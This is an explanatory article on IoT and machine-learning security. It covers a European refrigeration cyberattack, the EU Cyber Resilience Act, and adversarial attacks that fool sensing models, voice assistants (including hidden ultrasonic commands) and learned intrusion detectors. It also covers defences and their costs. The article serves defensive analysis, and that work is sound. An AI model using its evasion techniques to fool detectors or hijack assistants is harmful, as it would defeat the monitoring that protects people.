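A second wave hit shops in at least eight countries, from Sweden to Portugal, on the night of 1 to 2 November, according to *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* gives the number of countries as nine. The Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel had begun securing its customers' systems after the French attack, but around a tenth were still unfixed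 three weeks later, including some in the affected shops. In early November, the French blood service confirmed that cold rooms at three blood banks had recorded a temperature spike after an intrusion at one of its refrigeration suppliers, Help Net Security reports.

France attributes the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. CERT-FR's evidence includes shared attack infrastructure, traces of Farsi and early publicity on a site linked to the unit. Iran denies involvement, and no government has attributed the November wave, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, which relays an Ars Technica report.

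In the October attack, the attackers found their targets with FOFA, a search tool for connected equipment, and then changed ordinary settings on refrigeration controllers. CERT-FR's account mentions no AI in the controllers or the attackers' tools. Someone could still have used a chatbot to write a script, but the attack did not depend on it. The attack shows how much physical damage an ordinary device compromise can do.

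The 2 to 8 °C limit in the warehouse's compressor controller would not have stopped this attack, because a defrost cycle heats the equipment without changing the target temperature. The limit has to cover every setting that can add heat and be stored where a remote intruder can't change it. Sabcobel's chief executive says in Help Net Security that a thorough fix requires physical changes to the refrigeration units as well as a software update.

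### Do AI tools make these flaws cheaper to find?

Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to help reverse engineer how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. This work normally takes patience and some specialist knowledge. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* warns that AI coding tools make it easier for less skilled people to exploit device flaws.

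The Romo case supports that only in part. Azdoufal is a software engineer who runs AI at a property management company, not a beginner, and nobody measured how long the job would have taken him without the AI assistant. The assistant helped him build a client that could communicate with the broker. The missing permission check then became apparent when thousands of strangers' vacuums responded. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can make the preparatory work easier, but weaker evidence that it can help find flaws that are better hidden.

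The refrigeration cases suggest that attackers had little need to find new flaws, because fixes were slow to reach devices. Most of the exposed French controllers already had known vulnerabilities. Claroty had reported 23 vulnerabilities in the XWEB controllers to CISA, which published them in February, and SecurityScorecard suspects that attackers were still using one of them in November.

A simple formula shows why that matters:

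days exposed = (D + w + i) − A

Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders and attackers each take 200 days to find a flaw, the maker takes another 30 days to write a fix, and owners take another 400 days to install it. The devices are exposed for 430 days after attackers find the flaw. If AI cuts both searches to 10 days, the devices are still exposed for 430 days, but the exposure starts 190 days earlier.

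If only the defenders have the tool, the formula gives an exposure of 240 days. That is optimistic, because once the maker publishes the fix on day 40, attackers can compare the old and new software and work out what it repaired. If they do this the same day, the exposure is 400 days. AI could speed up that comparison too. If the maker no longer supports the device, the exposure has no end, and a faster search by defenders achieves little unless the owner disconnects or replaces the device.

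AI tools probably make flaws easier for both makers and attackers to find, though these cases don't measure by how much. Makers have more to gain before a product goes on sale, when they can fix a flaw in every unit at once. They also have more to gain when the flaw is in a cloud service such as DJI's broker, because a fix on the server protects all the vacuums without waiting for owners to install an update. Attackers are likely to benefit most where devices are old and updates are slow, as in much of IoT.

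The UK's National Cyber Security Centre strongly expects criminals to use AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the centre's annual review. This forecast concerns how criminals will use their access, and gives little indication of how much effort or money it takes to discover a flaw.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

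The EU addresses insecure devices mainly through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It also covers the maker's own cloud processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, so a broker like the Romo's would generally be covered. The Act excludes medical devices that fall under the EU's separate medical rules. Duties specific to AI are mostly in the EU AI Act.

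The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Rules for the bodies that will assess products have applied since 11 June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products and any severe security incident affecting them. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

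The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must assess a product's security risks. Where those risks make it relevant, they must sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also protect it against unauthorised access, protect the integrity of its data and programs, and limit the interfaces open to attack. Together, these duties address the factory password, the exposed web page and the missing check on DJI's broker. A maker that breaks the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

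Makers must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long they expect the product to be used. This period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. A company that expects its temperature probes to last twelve years can't normally stop supporting them after five. Some makers have started to adjust. Danfoss says its AK-SM 800A controller software has strong security by default from version 4 onward, and cites the Act as one of the reasons.

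The Act puts duties on makers, importers and distributors, but doesn't oblige a supermarket to install an update or take a controller off the internet. Danfoss still supported the AK-SM 800A in October, but attackers compromised some of these controllers because nobody had installed the updates, according to Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés*. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 come under the reporting duty, but the design requirements apply to them only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. The 527 unsupported controllers in the French scan will therefore remain as they are until their owners disconnect or replace them.

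## How do small changes to an input fool a device's sensing model?

Evasion works even on a device with no ordinary security flaw, and the change to the input can be very small. For example, a strong password keeps an intruder out of a warehouse camera's settings, but it doesn't control what the intruder shows the camera from the loading bay.

### Why many small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model. Suppose the warehouse has an anomaly detector that multiplies each input feature, such as a rack's temperature or the compressor's power use, by a weight and adds up the results:

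score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The constant b sets the baseline, and the detector raises an alarm when the score is above 0. The detector has 10 features, each with a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, and the current readings score 2.0, so the alarm sounds. To silence it, an attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by 0.5 and raises every feature that has a negative weight by 0.5. Each change reduces the score by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Together, the ten changes reduce it by 2.5, to −0.5, so the alarm no longer sounds.

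If the detector has 100 features with weights of size 0.5, changing each feature by 0.05 is enough, because 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 is also 2.5. A 96 by 96 pixel colour picture has 27,648 input values, and with the same weights, changing each by less than 0.0002 would be enough. Models with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, which reduces the attacker's advantage but removes it only if the weights shrink as fast as the number of inputs grows.

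Random noise of the same size does much less damage because most of it cancels out. If each of the 100 features moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.5 × 0.05 × √100 = 0.25, a tenth of the shift the attacker causes. A model can therefore work well with a noisy sensor and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of every change.

### From one step to many

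A neural network has no single row of weights to read off, so the attacker uses the gradient, a list of slopes that gives the effect of each input on the model's error. Training uses gradients too. It measures the error with a number called the loss, L, and adjusts the parameters θ to reduce it. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

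x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

Here y is the correct answer and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, and ε is the size of the change to each feature. For the linear detector, this formula gives the changes in the example.

FGSM measures the slopes only once, at the original input. In a neural network they can change along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and measures them again each time:

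xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ; θ), y))]

The projection Π keeps every feature within ε of its original value. If ε is 0.05 and the steps have moved a feature by 0.07, the projection reduces the change to 0.05.

PGD's extra steps help more in some cases than in others. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked a small network that reads brain signals from 22 channels and works out which of four movements a person is imagining. Using PGD with 20 steps instead of FGSM lowered the network's accuracy by less than one additional percentage point. The difference was larger on small photographs in *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026), where FGSM cut a model's accuracy from 85.3 to 50 per cent and PGD cut it to 38 per cent.

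Researchers disagree about whether the linear example explains why neural networks are vulnerable. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that it does, because networks behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks behave less linearly in the FGSM direction than in a random one. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots and autonomous vehicles, attributes the vulnerability to near-linear behaviour in one passage and to non-linearity in another. The linear example still shows how small changes can accumulate, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

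### Fooling the model and fooling the sensor

The formulas describe changes to numbers in a file, but an attacker in a loading bay has to change the light or sound that reaches the device. That change must still fool the model after passing through the air, the lens or microphone, and the device's own processing.

Attacks on a sensing model differ in whether the sensor still records the scene accurately. A camera takes an accurate picture of a patterned jacket, but the model misreads it, and retraining the model may help. Other attacks corrupt the sensor's output, so even a perfect model would be wrong, and defending against them requires a change to the sensor or a second source of information. This distinction is more useful here than the one Xing and colleagues draw, which classifies adversarial attacks as digital and sensor spoofing as physical. Their classification has no obvious place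 for the jacket, a physical object aimed at the model.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested altered speech on a speech recognition system, using 100 English utterances from three speakers. The researchers played each one through a loudspeaker in a room, recorded it on smartphones and passed the recording to the system. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, was 7.45 per cent for unaltered speech and 78.23 per cent for altered speech. Both versions went through the same equipment, so the loudspeaker and the room do not explain the difference. The error rate for altered speech would make a voice assistant useless. To make the assistant obey a chosen command, an attacker would need to produce one specific wrong transcript, and the error rate does not measure how often that happens.

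In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent voice commands to six smartphones as ultrasound travelling through solid material. People can't hear ultrasound, but a microphone is not perfectly linear, and part of its output is proportional to the square of the incoming signal. When the amplitude of an ultrasonic tone varies with the waveform of speech, this squaring produces a copy of the speech at audible frequencies in the recording, which the speech model transcribes correctly. The attack activated the voice assistants more than 89.8 per cent of the time.

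*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit et al., 2025) describes an attack that shines an infrared torch through a printed transparent film onto traffic signs. People see an ordinary sign, but a camera without an infrared filter also records a pattern designed to mislead the model. The equipment cost less than US$50, and the attack succeeded in up to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the conditions. It also worked on a camera in a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The attacker needs to query the model and see its confidence scores but does not need its parameters. Many security cameras rely on infrared at night, so a warehouse's camera could have the same weakness, though the experiments used traffic signs.

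### What light, angle, noise and distance do to the results

The infrared attack weakens as the surroundings get brighter, because the torch has a fixed power. Zimmer and colleagues modelled this effect from measurements between 100 and 6,000 lux, a unit of illumination. Full daylight is usually above 10,000 lux, so their model applies mainly to shaded, overcast and indoor scenes. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a deliberately scratched camera lens cover that shifted a model's estimates of how far away a vehicle was. The effect depended on the angle of the light, which an attacker can do little to control when the source is the sun. Under favourable conditions, the shift was substantially larger than the model's ordinary error.

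Distance affects an attack because a pattern farther from the camera covers fewer pixels. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested stickers along the edges of traffic signs. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack succeeded close to 80 per cent of the time. The rate fell with distance but stayed similar across viewing angles. The test signs were printed on A4 paper, which is 21 centimetres wide. A sign 60 centimetres wide would look the same size to the camera from almost three times as far away, so the distances in the experiment understate the range of a full-size version.

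Audio experiments can be even more controlled. The recordings for *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) were made in a soundproof studio, with the microphone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the equipment but reveals little about what happens in a room with background noise. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tested conditions closer to ordinary use, playing ten altered clips three times each from a laptop to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri. Its purpose was to protect speakers' privacy by making their speech hard to transcribe. Some clips failed at 10 centimetres because the assistants still recognised most of the words.

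The number of trials limits what a high success rate can show. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. That is careful by the standards of the field, but a patch that works 86 per cent of the time would still succeed in all 20 trials about 5 per cent of the time.

An attack's measured success also depends on how the experiment defines success. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested attacks on person detectors with cameras 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, much like the one over the warehouse's loading door. Preliminary analysis found no significant difference between the two settings, which favours the attacker. However, the experiment counted a detection as a failure if the model's box around the person was too inaccurate, even if the model had recognised that somebody was there,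 so an intruder alarm would probably still have sounded in those cases.

An intruder also has to stay hidden for more than one picture. Suppose the warehouse camera takes 25 pictures a second and the intruder needs ten seconds to cross the loading bay. A pattern that works in 95 per cent of pictures leaves the intruder visible in about 12 of the 250. That is enough to trigger an alarm that requires one detection, but not one that requires 20. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends testing the whole surveillance system and reporting whether attacks persist over time and across different sensors.

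### Does shrinking a model make it easier to fool?

Engineers shrink a model to fit it onto a microcontroller, the small chip in a probe or doorbell. They commonly quantise it by rounding its numbers, often to 8 bits, and they can also prune it by removing the connections that matter least. Published claims conflict on how quantisation affects security. Vassilev and colleagues warn that rounding can amplify an attack, while Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, found 8-bit models generally more robust than full-precision ones.

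Rounding can erase a small change or enlarge it. If a probe rounds temperatures to the nearest 0.1 °C, a change from 4.11 to 4.14 disappears because both become 4.1. A change from 4.14 to 4.16 grows from 0.02 to 0.1 because the values become 4.1 and 4.2.

Costa and Pinto tested an attack called Square, which makes random square-shaped changes to a picture and keeps those that increase the model's error. It reduced a full-precision model's accuracy from 88.3 to 6.1 per cent, but the 8-bit version's only from 87.5 to 82.3 per cent. When they used the full-precision model to create the altered pictures and then gave them to the 8-bit model, the 8-bit model's accuracy fell to 29.9 per cent. Many adversarial examples therefore worked on the 8-bit model, even though Square had difficulty finding them when it searched on that model directly.

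The likely reason is gradient masking, in which the slopes that an attack relies on are hidden but the model's weakness remains. Rounding turns the model's smooth response into a series of steps. A small change to the input usually stays on the same step, so the output doesn't change and the attacker can't tell which direction to adjust the input. An attacker can avoid this problem by working out the change on a smooth copy of the model.

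Costa and Pinto also argue that 8-bit models have a margin of safety. An attack called Boundary, which needs only the model's final answers, fooled both the full-precision and 8-bit versions almost completely, but it had to change the 8-bit model's pictures about seven times as much (1.38 against 0.19 on the researchers' scale). The margin looks smaller against AutoAttack, which combines several methods. Pictures that it altered by an average of only 0.17 to fool the full-precision model also reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy to 9.8 per cent. Much of the apparent margin may therefore come from Boundary's difficulty in searching a model whose output changes in steps.

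Huckelberry and colleagues attacked an 8-bit model by training a smooth copy of it on its outputs for 50,000 pictures. They then used projected gradient descent on the copy to produce altered pictures, which cut the 8-bit model's accuracy by 47.3 percentage points and the full-precision version's by 44.6. These nearly equal losses suggest that the two versions share most of their weaknesses, although the researchers describe the attack as specific to quantised hardware because rival methods do better on full-precision models. The attack was weaker on a person detector, where the 8-bit model lost at most 12.7 points.

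*Breaking TinyML* estimates that an attacker would need between half an hour and 3.4 hours of access to one of three common development boards to collect the model's answers. The attacker bypasses the camera and feeds pictures straight into the hardware. The paper also warns about reusable stickers and printed clothing, but its experiments did not test them.

Rehman and Shafique's comparison is better controlled because it applies the same attack to several versions of the same brain-signal model. The figures are averages over nine people, and random guessing would give 25 per cent.

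| Version of the model | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| 8-bit | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| Half the connections removed | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% of the connections removed | 26.0% | 24.0% |

The first three versions are about equally easy to fool. The last one loses only two points under attack, but that doesn't show it is robust, because it was hardly better than guessing before the attack. A different network for the same task kept about 42 per cent accuracy under attack, whether compressed or not, so the choice of network mattered far more than compression. When the researchers ran the 8-bit versions, which had been simulated until then, on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for AI devices, 95 to 98 per cent of the predictions matched those from the simulations.

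Results from other work on pruning are more mixed. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies found moderate pruning helpful and heavy pruning harmful, but its own experiments found little effect on fault-free hardware. It also helps buyers to check what a maker means by "robust". Da Silva and dos Santos Neto (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, found that some compression methods preserved or even improved robustness to natural image corruption. That helps in conditions such as fog, but natural corruption is a much easier test than an attack, as the random-noise example shows.

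On this evidence, storing a model in 8 bits neither defends it against adversarial examples nor makes it much more vulnerable. A claim that it protects a device deserves little weight unless someone has also tested the 8-bit model with adversarial examples made on a full-precision copy.

### What defences cost on small hardware

Adversarial training tackles the weakness in the model itself. Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss even after the worst permitted change, δ, to each example:

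min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

During training, PGD generates an approximately worst-case input, and the model learns to give the right answer for it. Twenty PGD steps require roughly 20 extra gradient calculations per example, but this work happens on a large computer before the model reaches the device, and the finished model is no bigger or slower. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites a survey that found adversarial training viable on microcontrollers, but not several more resource-intensive countermeasures such as TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic.

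Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on inputs that nobody has tampered with. In Costa and Pinto's tests, adversarial training with PGD reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy on small photographs from 87.5 to 81.8 per cent. On a task that asks whether a person is in the picture, accuracy fell from 91 to 78.5 per cent, which means the model made more than twice as many mistakes. In the warehouse, such a model could miss more intruders on ordinary nights but fewer on the rare night when one wears a patterned jacket. A model that recognises diseases of coffee plants lost only about one percentage point, so the loss has to be measured for each task. None of the four training methods that Costa and Pinto tested stopped adversarial examples made for full-precision models from also fooling 8-bit ones.

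*Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) presents a method intended to preserve, after pruning or quantisation, a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. A guarantee for small changes to every pixel would not cover a large printed patch, which changes a few pixels greatly.

Other defences check or clean the input at run time. Costa and Pinto found that cleaning worked well against small changes and poorly against large ones. One method needed a second neural network so large that they could test it only on their smallest images.

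*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) avoids much of that computation by monitoring a microcontroller's power use, which varies with the activity inside the model. The detector compares the power trace for each input with traces from normal inputs and flags unusual ones. In 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. The three attack methods tested aim only to change the model's answer. An attacker who knew about the detector would also try to keep the power use normal, so the tests are weaker evidence that it would catch such an attack. The detector also requires extra circuitry to measure power. If its statistical assumptions hold, the chosen threshold allows one false alarm in 100,000 normal inputs, or about nine a day for a device that makes ten decisions a second.

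Attacks that exploit a sensor's physics need physical defences. An infrared filter blocks the torch pattern but makes a camera perform worse in the dark. Liu and colleagues also built a defence that plays its own ultrasound to disrupt hidden commands. It blocked more than 98 per cent of them without affecting normal speech, but the device needs a suitable ultrasonic source.

With cross-checking, an attacker must fool two sensors at once. Suppose one trick hides a person from the camera 80 per cent of the time and a separate trick defeats the switch on the loading door 10 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, both succeed together 8 per cent of the time, though this figure is a calculation from assumed rates, not a measured result. Two cameras running the same model would not be independent, because one jacket could fool both. Even different sensors may share a weakness, and *Physical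 Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* describes research on evading visible-light and infrared cameras together. Xing and colleagues call for advances in combining sensors.

A second sensor costs money and uses battery power, and the system needs a rule for when the two disagree. Zimmer and colleagues point out that if a car's camera reads a speed limit of 20 km/h where its map lists 80, the car will probably brake, so an attacker can cause harm just by creating the conflict. If the warehouse shuts down its compressor whenever two thermometers disagree, an attacker needs to fool only one of them to spoil the vaccines. A safer rule would be to keep the cooling at its last safe setting and call the night manager.

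## How do attackers evade or overload learned intrusion detectors?

Small changes to a network intrusion detector's inputs can add up to a wrong answer, just as they can in systems that process images or sound. Attackers have less freedom with network traffic, though, because the receiving computer will discard anything that breaks a protocol's rules.

### From packets to features

Computers split data into packets. A program called a flow exporter groups the packets of one conversation into a flow and writes a row of statistics about it. Many learned detectors classify this row without inspecting the packets' contents.

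Suppose an intruder on the warehouse's gateway uploads camera footage to an outside server. Over 2 seconds, the gateway sends 300 packets containing 240,000 bytes, and the server answers with 150 short packets. The row for this upload therefore has a duration of 2 seconds, a total of 450 packets, a sending rate of 150 packets a second and a total rate of 225 packets a second. The IDS raises an alarm because the warehouse's normal messages are much shorter.

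An attacker can't edit the row of features the detector reads, and has to change the traffic that produces it. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts these features by how much control an attacker has over them. An attacker can directly change a flow's duration by waiting, the number of packets sent by adding more, and the number of bytes sent by padding packets. These changes in turn change totals and rates. The paper treats the protocol, the ports and the other side's replies as fixed.

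If the intruder stretches the upload to 3 seconds, the sending rate falls to 100 packets a second and the total rate to 150. If an experimenter instead edits only the duration in a table, the row still shows 225 packets a second alongside 450 packets and 3 seconds. A detector that accepts this row has made a mistake, but nobody could exploit it because no real upload could produce those values.

A consistent row can still describe an attack that no longer works. A denial-of-service flood succeeds because packets arrive faster than the target can handle them, so spreading the same packets over three times as long may make it harmless. A server also normally acknowledges extra packets, and these replies would change a column that the experiment holds fixed. Only a test with real traffic would show either effect.

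Many experiments have ignored these limits. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) reviewed 17 earlier attacks and judged that only six preserved the relationships between features. Attacks succeed less often in experiments that repair altered records to fit the protocol.

### Malicious traffic that looks average

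Debicha and colleagues tested an attacker who cannot see or query the target detector. They used BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, two public datasets recorded on test networks at UNSW Canberra, and gave half of each to the defender and half to the attacker. The attacker trained a substitute detector on its share of the data. It then moved the duration, packet count and byte count of each malicious flow towards the benign average until the substitute classified the flow as benign or the attempt reached its step limit. The researchers then ran the altered flows through the defender's detectors.

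The four kinds of detector were k-nearest neighbours (which compares a flow with similar known ones), decision trees, random forests and XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small trees). All of them scored above 90 per cent on the usual measures before the attack. Afterwards, they caught between 49 and 64 per cent of the altered malicious flows on average, with XGBoost doing best. Detection varied widely by type of attack. XGBoost's detection of distributed denial-of-service traffic in BoT-IoT fell from 100 to 14 per cent, and every model's detection of backdoor traffic in ToN-IoT fell from over 90 to under 10 per cent. The changes to the flows were small. In ToN-IoT, average shifts in duration ranged from 0.1 to about 1 second.

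These results are more realistic than those from attacks that can change any feature. The less restricted attack on ToN-IoT in *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* left a model wrong almost every time. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a detector can still catch some attacks when the attacker can change only three features.

Debicha and colleagues describe an outsider who builds an imitation of the victim's network from public information, but in their experiment the attacker used records from the same test network as the defender's. This was an unusual advantage, since an imitation built from public information would probably match the victim's network less well. The experiment also altered flow records without sending packets, so it doesn't show that the floods and backdoors would still have worked.

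Ennaji and colleagues' attack doesn't need a substitute. The attacker makes slight random changes to traffic and measures the effects on the detector's computer, including its response time, processor load, memory use and dropped packets. The attacker then uses statistical tests to identify the features that seem to cause these effects. The researchers call the attack adaptive because it adjusts to these effects, not because it is designed around a known defence. The target was a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a general network dataset rather than an IoT one. Its accuracy fell from 99.25 to 48 per cent, and the share of attacks it detected fell from 97 to 44 per cent.

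The paper describes this as a strict black-box attack, but an outsider normally can't read a detector's processor load and memory use. An intruder with administrator rights on the warehouse's gateway could read them, but could also switch the detector off.

The published procedure also shifts each chosen feature separately, including duration, total packets and packets per second, so the shifted values can be inconsistent. For example, if a flow of 100 packets in 10 seconds becomes 115 packets in 12 seconds, its rate should fall from 10 to about 9.6 packets a second, but a separate upward shift would raise it above 10.

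The reported scores raise a further problem. For a detector that catches a share R of attacks and has a precision P (the share of its alarms that are correct), the error rate on a test set with a malicious share m is

error rate = m × [(1 − R) + R × (1/P − 1)]

Before the attack, precision and recall were both 97 per cent and the error rate was 0.75 per cent, which implies that about an eighth of the test flows were malicious. The scores after the attack, including a precision of 48 per cent, imply that half of the flows were malicious. The two sets of scores therefore don't seem to describe the same mix of traffic, and the size of the fall in performance is uncertain. The later scores also imply false alarms on nearly half of the benign flows. An outside attacker who alters only their own malicious traffic wouldn't cause those false alarms, but the published procedure shifts every sample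 in the data it receives.

### Harmless messages that raise alarms

Attackers can also deliberately cause false alarms. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, tested this with MQTT, the messaging protocol that the DJI vacuums use. Their attacker already controls one industrial device that is allowed to publish messages, but knows nothing about the detector's architecture, parameters or training data. The device sends genuine-looking sensor readings with harmless padding that changes the messages' length but not their meaning.

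This experiment did send packets, and a standard MQTT broker in the researchers' laboratory accepted the padded messages. The researchers extracted features from the recorded traffic and gave 83,016 messages to four neural-network detectors trained on Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial IoT traffic. All four detectors had correctly classified every ordinary MQTT message in the original data, but one labelled 80.19 per cent of the new messages as attacks, and the other three labelled all of them as attacks.

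That perfect record arose because about a fifth of the benign packets in Edge-IIoTset are MQTT packets and none of its 14 attack types uses MQTT, so a detector could learn that MQTT traffic is always safe. The padded messages were unlike anything it had learned from. Across all features, they were on average about five times as far from the ordinary MQTT messages as real attacks were. One detector used no MQTT features but still failed, because padding a message also changes the length of the packet that carries it.

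Message length contributed most to one detector's wrong answers, according to SHAP scores. Another influential feature was the TCP checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. A checksum changes with almost any change to a packet and does not indicate the sender's intentions, so a detector that relies on it has probably learned a quirk of its dataset.

The main comparison uses padded messages from the researchers' laboratory and ordinary ones from Edge-IIoTset, so the change of network may have caused some of the alarms. Testing unpadded messages from the same laboratory would separate the effect of padding from that of the network. If those messages also raised alarms, it would suggest that the padding matters less and that the detectors mistake ordinary traffic from an unfamiliar network for an attack.

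### Why a small false-alarm rate is a large problem

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and the detector catches 90 per cent of the malicious ones. False alarms come from the other 999,900 flows. The last column is based on an analyst spending 30 seconds on each alarm, the figure Ahsan and Liu use in one of their simulations.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true | Analyst hours a day |
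|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% | 84 |
| 5% | 49,995 | 90 | 0.2% | 417 |

With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, there are about 10,000 false alarms and 90 true ones, and checking them all would take more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. At 5 per cent, there are about 50,000 false alarms. The detector with the 1 per cent rate would look excellent on a test set that is half malicious, because the higher proportion of attacks would make about 99 per cent of its alarms true.

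Measuring accuracy also obscures the problem. The detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate classifies about 99 per cent of all flows correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would score higher, at about 99.99 per cent.

An operator who receives this many alarms will usually make the detector less sensitive, group its alarms or stop reading them. Any of these can help an intruder, so an intruder may gain as much by triggering false alarms as by hiding from the detector.

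Ahsan and Liu simulated a security team that can check 120 alarms an hour and receives slightly fewer than that. When about 1 to 16 per cent of the alarms were deliberate false ones, the total waiting time of the genuine alarms over a day rose from 9.49 to 11.41 hours. Each of the more than 2,300 alarms waited only about three seconds longer.

The simulation probably understates the effect of an uncontrolled flood, because it keeps the total number of alarms below the team's capacity of 120 an hour. It has 50,000 devices that each send one message a second. If an attacker controlled 1 per cent of them and the detector flagged 80 per cent of their messages, it would raise 400 alarms a second, or 1.44 million an hour.

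Real alarm systems can combine repeated alarms from one device, which would reduce the flood to one entry per device. An analyst who opened that entry would find harmless sensor readings and might dismiss it. But an attacker does control the device, so the false alarms might lead a careful analyst to the intrusion. Ahsan and Liu expect attackers to use separate devices for the false alarms and the real attack.

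### Training and choosing defences

Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, report one of the most encouraging defence results. They trained XGBoost on NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a dataset of more than 13 million flows that includes nine types of attack. Flows altered with the fast gradient sign method reduced the model's accuracy to 39.4 per cent. After they added altered flows to the training data, its accuracy was 95.3 per cent on clean data and 94.5 per cent on altered data.

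It is unclear how the altered flows were made. The fast gradient sign method needs the slope of the model's error with respect to each input, and XGBoost doesn't have a useful one. Its trees check whether features pass thresholds, such as whether a flow lasted more than 1.5 seconds. Changing the duration from 1.2 to 1.3 seconds doesn't change the result of that check, so the slope is zero, and at 1.5 seconds the output jumps. Applying the method directly would therefore change almost nothing. XGBoost is a "gradient boosting" method, but the gradients it uses in training are slopes of the error with respect to its predictions, not the features of a flow.

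The gradients could have come from a neural network trained as a substitute. Ennaji and colleagues describe earlier work by Anthi and colleagues that attacked random forests in this way. Gurung and colleagues give the formula but don't say which model supplied the gradients, how large the changes were, or whether any limits kept the altered flows valid. The 94.5 per cent result therefore shows that the model learned to handle one kind of altered record, of unknown strength. The test used the same one-step method as the training and included no adaptive attack on the retrained model.

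The model would also raise many false alarms. It recognised 98 per cent of benign flows in the clean test and 96 per cent in the adversarial one. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that would mean roughly 20,000 to 40,000 false alarms. This weakness is easy to miss in the overall accuracy because only 27 per cent of the test flows were benign. Poor detection of rare attacks is easy to miss for the same reason, since they also make up a small share of the flows. The model caught 30 per cent of "man-in-the-middle" flows, in which an attacker secretly relays traffic between two parties, in the clean test and 28 per cent in the adversarial one.

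Adversarial training can also make a detector worse at recognising other attacks. Ahsan and Liu retrained their detectors on padded messages, and all of them learned to classify these as harmless. One detector's overall accuracy barely fell, from 95 to about 94 per cent, but its detection of port scans, in which an attacker looks for open services, fell from 51 per cent to zero. In the version with the smallest overall losses, its correct identification of SQL injection attacks fell from 92 to 19 per cent because it mistook most of them for password attacks. An operator would still get an alarm for those, but with the wrong label. Another of the four detectors fell to about 52 per cent accuracy.

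Debicha and colleagues left their detectors unchanged and put a filter in front of them. The filter combines the votes of 13 small models that each examine one feature, so none of them can detect that a flow's rate doesn't match its duration and packet count. The better of two voting methods raised average detection of altered attacks from 49–64 per cent to 63–74 per cent. Checking a flow took about 2.3 times as long as with a single classifier. The results include detection rates but not the number of extra false alarms, and the filter was tested on the same attack it was trained on.

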